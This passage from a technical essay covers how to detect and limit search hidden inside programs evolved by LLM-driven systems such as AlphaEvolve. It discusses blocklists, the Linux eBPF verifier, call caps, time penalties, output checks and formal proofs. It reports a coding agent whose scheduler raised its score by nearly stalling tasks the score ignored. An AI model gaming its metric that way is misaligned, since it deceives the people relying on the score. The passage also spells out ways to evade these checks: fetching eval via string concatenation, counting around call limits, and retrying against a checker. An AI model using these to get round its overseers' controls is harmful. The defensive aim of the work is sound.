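The last step is to assess risk. This step applies even when the earlier ones find no search, because a program can do harm without searching. Programs that pass the static check should still go through at least some of the later steps, since a strict filter can miss a whole family of searches.

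A clean result means that these methods found no search in the version tested, with the inputs and time limits the reviewer used. It is weaker evidence in runs where most surviving programs are optimizers. Suppose the whole procedure detects 90 percent of the programs that search and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If 600 of 1,000 programs search, 60 of the 440 programs it clears, or 14 percent, will be ones that search. If only 100 of the 1,000 search, that falls to 10 of 865, or about 1 percent.

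A program that can download or generate code needs continued monitoring, because the reviewer has not tested the code it will run later.

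## How embedded search can be restricted

A developer who finds a search in an evolved program, or cannot rule one out, can still limit what the program can do. Some limits apply to the code the outer search may write, and others to the running program, its memory or its output.

### Letting only a formula evolve

One option is to keep almost all of the program fixed and let the outer search write only a single formula, such as Borg's rule for ranking machines. Such a formula can only return a number, and it has no loops, stores nothing and cannot call a solver.

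A skeleton alone does not limit the evolved function to a formula. FunSearch's evolved functions were ordinary Python, and the function for assigning rides compared the rides itself. The evaluator also has to reject any candidate that contains more than arithmetic. Even then, the surrounding code may use the formula as an objective, as Borg does, so the whole system can still search.

The disadvantage of this restriction depends on how much the formula can express. Dwivedula and colleagues considered several designs for their cache experiment. If the language model also wrote the data structures, the candidates would be longer and contain more errors. If the data structures came from a known policy, the model could not discover rules that use other information, such as which items the cache recently discarded. They chose a fixed queue and gave the evolved function a wide range of measurements,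 which made the task simple enough for a small, cheap model.

In its AlphaEvolve guide, Google Cloud warns users against narrowing the search too far. If AlphaEvolve can change only the single parameter of a linear model, a grid search, which tries values at regular intervals, would work just as well. Google Cloud recommends enforcing hard limits with fixed code and softer ones with penalties in the evaluator.

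### Limiting the language

A developer can also let whole programs evolve but forbid certain operations. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* tells users to check each candidate's syntax before running it, and to severely penalize any that use `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. The first two run text as code, so a program could use them to run a search that a language model had just written. `getattr` looks up attributes by name, so a program could use it to find `eval` by joining two halves of its name.

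Lists of forbidden names tend to have gaps. In Python, for example, `vars(builtins)["ev" + "al"]` retrieves `eval` without using that name or `getattr`. A list of permitted operations and libraries is safer because it excludes everything the developer did not think of. Even if the permitted libraries are loaded outside the evolvable code, a Python function can import others with its own import statement. Running the program on a machine that has only the permitted libraries and no network connection prevents this.

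These measures stop a program from calling a ready-made solver, but it can still write its own search. The annealing loop needs only random numbers and an exponential function, and a program can compute both in a few lines. Banning libraries may also make scores harder to improve, since edits that added or removed a library were the most likely to raise the score in the EvoTrace runs.

A stricter choice is a total language, in which every program is certain to stop. Such a language typically has no open-ended `while` loop. The number of passes through a loop must be fixed before the loop starts, and a function may call itself only on a smaller input. Rocq, a system for writing machine-checked proofs, requires that its functions always stop. The drawback is that a loop meant to run until nothing improves needs an explicit limit, and a server that waits for requests indefinitely needs some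 code outside the language.

A total language still permits search. The short recursive function `improve`, which performs a local search, would be acceptable because its counter `left` falls by one with each call. Bounded loops also leave room for very large searches:

```
for a in range(1000):
    for b in range(1000):
        for c in range(1000):
            best = max(best, trial(a, b, c), key=score)
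```

The language guarantees that the program will stop, but it can still run for a long time. Its three loops make 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 trials, or one billion, which take about 17 minutes at one microsecond each. A fourth loop would raise the count to a trillion and the time to nearly 12 days.

### Evolving code for the Linux kernel

Linux applies similar limits to code that users add to its kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. Its eBPF framework lets users load small programs into the kernel after a verifier has checked them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that the verifier checks that a program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and stops on every input.

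The verifier checks an ordinary loop pass by pass and rejects the program if this takes more than a million instructions, so it would reject a loop that ran the billion trials above. But Linux also has a helper function that repeats a block of code up to about eight million times, and the verifier does not have to check every pass. Programs can nest calls to this helper, so a large search remains possible.

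The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because it tracks each value only approximately. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. If the first block takes u bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − u, so the two always fit. The verifier records only that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It therefore concludes that the second block could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

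This strictness wastes part of the outer search. Dwivedula and colleagues told their model to write rules for network traffic without unbounded loops, locks or floating-point numbers, but the verifier at first rejected more than a third of the candidates. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic and missing checks for division by zero. By comparison, 92 percent of their cache functions, which were written for an ordinary simulator, compiled on the first try.

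Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026), in *Polymorph*, had similar trouble when they evolved rules for which file data Linux should keep in memory. With OpenEvolve, a large share of the attempts failed to compile or run, and a second evolutionary system produced nothing that the verifier accepted. Zhang (2026), in *MorphSched*, separated the repair of rejected code from the search for better strategies. The resulting schedulers, which decide when each task gets a processor, passed the verifier and stayed stable in 120 test configurations without manual edits. The failures therefore seem to depend on both the language and how the outer search handles errors.

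Another remedy is for a program to come with a proof of its own safety, which a small checker in the kernel confirms. This has allowed thousands of safe programs that the verifier alone would reject. However, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one such checker, some of which would have let unsafe programs through. An outer search that submits thousands of candidates is more likely to hit such a bug by chance than a programmer who submits a few. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker and proved it correct.

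The verifier does not judge what a program achieves. Sysman and colleagues had a coding agent write a scheduler and score its attempts on four workloads. On one workload, the agent's scheduler raised the measured output by almost stopping a group of tasks that the score did not count. Linux unloads a scheduler that stalls waiting tasks, but this slowdown was apparently not severe enough to trigger that safeguard.

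### Caps on the running program

A cap limits how much searching a program can do, whatever language it is in. The skeleton can count calls to the objective by wrapping it in another function:

```
def limited(objective, limit):
    calls = 0
    def counted(candidate):
        nonlocal calls
        calls += 1
        if calls > limit:
            raise OutOfBudget
        return objective(candidate)
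    return counted
```

Suppose the evolved program for five circles receives `limited(radius, 40_000)` in place of `radius`. The annealing loop calls `radius` four times per move, so it can make 10,000 moves instead of its usual 100,000. With the illustrative figures from the detection tests, its radius falls from 0.206 to 0.198, a loss of about 4 percent. In return, the shorter search is less likely to find a rare error in its objective.

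A program can get around this counter by using its own copy of the objective or an approximation that takes less computation. The hexagon programs of Kravatskiy and colleagues legitimately did something similar when each call to `improve` minimized a weighted sum that the language model had written. The operating system should therefore also cap memory and processor time. A limit on elapsed time is weaker because a program can search in several processes at once.

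Limiting the number of model calls is not enough, because one prompt can ask for fifty candidates. A cap on the total amount of text sent and received is harder to get around. All these limits have to be enforced outside the code that can change, because Zelikman and colleagues found that some generated programs bypassed a safeguard.

Limits set during evolution do not automatically apply when a developer copies the winning program into a product. Google Cloud recommends stopping any candidate program after 30 minutes at most and giving it a score such as −100,000. This protects the evolutionary run, but the developer has to set new limits in the product. The product must also return an answer when the program reaches a limit, so the skeleton should save the best valid solution found so far or fall back on a simple rule.

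### Charging for time or length

The evaluator can subtract a penalty for every second a search takes instead of cutting it off. For five circles, the grid rule takes almost no time. One version of the annealing program runs for 0.1 seconds and reaches a radius of 0.198, and another runs for one second and reaches 0.206. If the score is the radius minus the penalty, the three programs score as follows.

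| Penalty per second | Grid rule | Search for 0.1 seconds | Search for 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.206 |
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.148 | −0.294 |

Without a penalty, the one-second search scores highest. With a penalty of 0.05, it scores below the grid rule, but the shorter search still scores above both. The grid rule ranks first only when the penalty exceeds about 0.31 per second. A moderate penalty therefore shortens searches without eliminating them, and a penalty high enough to eliminate them also eliminates a 19 percent gain in radius.

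On a task with one fixed input, a stored answer would beat all three at any penalty, because it scores 0.207 and takes no time. A program may also avoid the penalty by doing its work before the timer starts or by saving results for a later run, so the evaluator should time the whole process from a clean start.

AlphaEvolve maximizes every metric it receives, so users who want fast programs submit the running time with a minus sign. They can include it in a single score or report it separately. With separate scores, the system can choose parents from the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one score without doing worse on another. A slow search and a fast rule can then both survive. The developer doesn't have to set a penalty for running time in advance, but someone still has to choose between the programs at the end.

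Penalizing code length tends to favor search, because a search loop can be shorter than a table of answers. A call to a library solver takes a single line, so it would receive a smaller penalty than even a short rule unless the evaluator also counted the library's code or banned the library. A length penalty would also encourage cramped code that is harder to review.

### Shipping the result instead of the searcher

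When the inputs are known in advance, the developer can run the search before deployment and ship only its result. For example, the 60-vertex graph for R(3, 13) is a list of which pairs of vertices are joined, and anyone can check it for triangles and for independent sets of 13 without trusting the program that found it. The list cannot use extra time, react to feedback or call a language model. This restriction does not reduce quality, because the developer can make the search as long and elaborate as they like beforehand.

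The checker has to be correct and test everything that matters. For example, a delivery route the program computed overnight may be valid but slow if both the search and the check rank routes by distance.

Shipping only precomputed results fails when inputs arrive during use and there are too many possibilities to prepare for. Suppose a delivery company serves 1,000 addresses and visits 20 of them each day. There are more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 addresses, so the company cannot store a route for each. It needs either a rule for choosing routes or a program that searches for them.

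Sysman and colleagues measured how much a fixed rule can reduce performance in such a case. They tested rules for keeping file data in memory on 11 recorded workloads, using later parts of the recordings that had played no role in writing the rules. The best of the rules that AI systems had written and fixed in advance raised throughput by 2.9 percent over Linux's default, compared with 4.2 percent for the best existing rule.

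Their own system, Polymorph, raised it by 8.4 percent. An AI agent wrote a general rule with adjustable settings, along with a small program to tune them, and no language model runs after that. The tuner tries one change at a time on the live system. It keeps a change only if performance beats a fresh measurement of the old setting by more than 4 percent twice in a row. The tuner is thus a local search that runs while the system is in use, much like the cache that adjusts its own weights. The general rule also differs in structure from the fixed ones, so the tuner may not account for the whole gain.

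For the scheduler, a program that adapts without searching did well. Polymorph's version measures how busy the processors are and how long tasks run each time they wake, then uses fixed thresholds to switch between three prepared settings. On four workloads used in development, it improved on Linux's default by an average factor of 3.08, compared with 3.95 for the agent's fixed scheduler, the one that neglected uncounted tasks. On two new workloads, the factors were 2.19 for Polymorph's version and 2.16 for the fixed scheduler. Two workloads are too few to rank the schedulers, but the fixed one's advantage clearly disappeared. A developer can therefore sometimes do the searching in advance, include a few of the resulting settings in the program, and use a simple rule to choose among them.

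### Clearing memory and checking outputs

If a program must search while in use, the developer can at least start every run from a clean copy, so that no run can build on the results or errors of earlier ones.

Starting each run from a clean copy of the program does not help if the program can leave information elsewhere, such as in a database, a message or a file that the next run reads. It also hurts the performance of programs that need their history, such as the evolved cache function and the policy for renting spot machines. It is better to let these programs save only specified data, of a fixed size and for a fixed time.

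An independent check can then decide whether an answer leaves the program:

```
answer = evolved_program(task)
backup = simple_rule(task)
if not valid(answer) or measured_cost(answer) > measured_cost(backup):
    answer = backup
```

`measured_cost` must not share code, and preferably not data, with the program's own objective. If both rely on the same faulty travel times, the same bad routes will pass the check. The check also takes time, and a strict one may reject good answers that it cannot confirm.

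Letting a program retry weakens the check on its answers. If the check wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a program that submits 1,000 independent bad answers has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. The program can then search for answers that pass the check, even if they are wrong. Allowing one attempt per task and not telling the program why it failed avoids most of this problem.

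### What formal proofs can add

Unlike tests, a formal proof can cover all of a program's inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Each of these proofs, described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), starts from a fuzz harness, a small program that developers already use to feed arbitrary data to a library in search of crashes. Software turns the harness and the library into a mathematical statement that the compiled program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent checker confirms it, so nobody has to read it. The proof shows that, on a modeled processor and operating system, the program ends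 normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without memory errors or failed internal checks.

A harness covers only one way of using a library. In an example by Lim and colleagues, the harness opens data, reads it once and closes it. The proof for that sequence is correct, but the library has a bug that appears on a second read. If the first read takes 40 of 64 bytes, a second read of 40 runs 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that generate every permitted sequence of calls, although proofs about them are harder.

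A proof of this kind could show that the annealing function `pack` always stops and accesses only its own memory, but `pack` would still anneal. A more specific proof could show that `pack` calls `radius` at most four times per move, which bounds the search in advance for every input.

Cai and colleagues proved that their checker always finishes within time and memory limits proportional to the size of its input. The checker sets a counter for each limit and reduces the counters before each loop or memory request that depends on the input.

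Proofs can also limit a program's effects. In a specification language for C, a clause called `assigns` lists the memory that a function may change. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs in an evolutionary search. A candidate earns one point for passing a basic check and another if automated provers confirm that the code meets its specification. In the best case, the search produced verified code for about 90 percent of the problems. But the language model wrote the specifications as well as the code, so a candidate could pass with a specification that required very little. A developer who wants to restrict a search should write the `assigns` clause and prevent the evolutionary process from changing it.

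The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem apply to RISC-V processors, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used processor family. Since every new version of a program needs its own proof, proving bounds for only the few finalists would probably take less work than proving them for every candidate.

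These proofs bound a program's time, calls and effects whether or not it searches, so they don't require a definition of optimization. They also don't establish whether the program optimizes. Proving that would require a definition precise enough to distinguish the annealing loop from a sorting routine.

### Forbidding search or bounding its reach

A ban on search is easiest to defend where a fixed rule works as well as search, as with the ring rule for 16 points and the evolved inlining rule. A fixed rule also gives the same answer whether it has one second or an hour, so a short test can be better evidence of its later behavior. A ban may even be useful for a cache, because allowing a cache to tune its own weights is the first step toward a system that rewrites itself.

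A ban on embedded search is hard to enforce in general code because no detector catches every search. If the evaluator rejects every program that a detector flags, and searching raises the score, the outer search will tend to select programs whose searches the detector misses. The ban would then leave the developer with optimizers that are harder to read than before.

Limiting what a program can affect avoids the problem of definition and addresses harm more directly. The Ramsey programs can try billions of graphs without affecting anything outside the computer. Polymorph's tuner acts on a live system, but it can change only a few numbers within a fixed rule. But a program with the wrong objective can still do damage within such limits. The tuner scores its settings by how many pages of memory programs touch per second, as a proxy for the throughput users want. Limiting the tuner's access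 would not reveal cases where the two diverge.

Banning embedded search makes sense where the form of the output enforces the ban, as with a finished graph or a formula limited to arithmetic, and where the ban reduces performance only slightly. For most other programs, limiting the search is more practical than trying to forbid it. The delivery planner, for example, could search for ten seconds with no network access and no memory of earlier runs. An independent check of travel times could then compare its route with a simple one before any driver receives it.
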